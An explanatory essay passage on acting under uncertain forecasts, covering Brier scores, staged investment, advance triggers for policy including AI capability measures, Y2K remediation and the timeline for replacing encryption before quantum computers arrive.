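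People should also discount cautious advice when its source has a financial interest. A Money Talks News article tells readers to keep saving, but it also recommends a service that finds financial advisers, and the site may earn commission when readers follow its links. People should not automatically disbelieve sources with a financial interest, however, because those sources often have the best information. The heads of AI companies usually promised new abilities earlier than they arrived, but most of those abilities did arrive.

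Scored forecasts give people another way to decide whom to trust. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70 percent to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and someone who gave it 20 percent scores 0.64. In a tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which improved their accuracy by roughly 10 percent. But most of the questions had answers within a year, and people deciding whether to save for retirement can't wait 20 years to see which forecaster was right. Skill may not carry over to new subjects either, since superforecasters underestimated recent progress in AI.

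Committing money in stages limits the loss if a forecast is wrong. The agency in Washington State would have lost far less by building its five reactors one at a time. But staging only helps if someone is prepared to stop. Japan reviewed its Fifth Generation project after each stage and still ran it for the full ten years. Companies may also feel unable to pause between stages while their rivals keep building.

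People can stop or speed up a plan more easily if they agree in advance on what will trigger the change. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which protects London from flooding, links future work on the river's defences to measurements such as sea level rise. In 2023 the planners brought forward the date for raising some of the defences from 2065 to 2050.

A trigger for action has to allow for the time the response will take. The sea rises slowly, but the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months. If a government needs two years to pass and enforce a law, that length will grow about a hundredfold at that rate, so the trigger has to be about a hundredth of the level that worries the government. If progress speeds up, the trigger will have to be even lower. Measurements can also become too imprecise to use. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain that nobody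 could have told whether the model had passed a trigger set at 40 hours.

Some choices work well whether progress is fast or slow. The Bank of England advises financial firms to use more than one supplier of critical software, which would protect them from AI-driven attacks and from ordinary failures such as the recent ones at Microsoft and Google. According to Kahn, the founders of Stripe wrote that they had been operating since January on the basis that the Singularity had begun. Preparing for more start-ups could benefit a payments company even if its founders are wrong about the Singularity. But some decisions have no such option. Governments must either halt the training of general-purpose AI, as Soares wants, or allow it.

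Precautions are also hard to evaluate afterwards, because success can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored dates with two-digit years, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Their work fixed real faults, but countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems, so it is unclear how much of the effort was necessary.

For some threats, waiting for proof means acting too late. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that banks use, and criminals can copy encrypted records now and read them once such a machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca compared three periods: x, the years the records must stay secret; y, the years it takes to replace the encryption; and z, the years until the machine exists. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will be exposed.

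Current guidance asks banks to replace the encryption on their most important systems by the end of 2031 and on all others by the end of 2035. If a bank encrypts a record the old way in late 2035 and has to keep it secret for ten years, the record would still be at risk in 2045. The bank therefore has to start work now, even if it thinks a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is more than fifteen years away.
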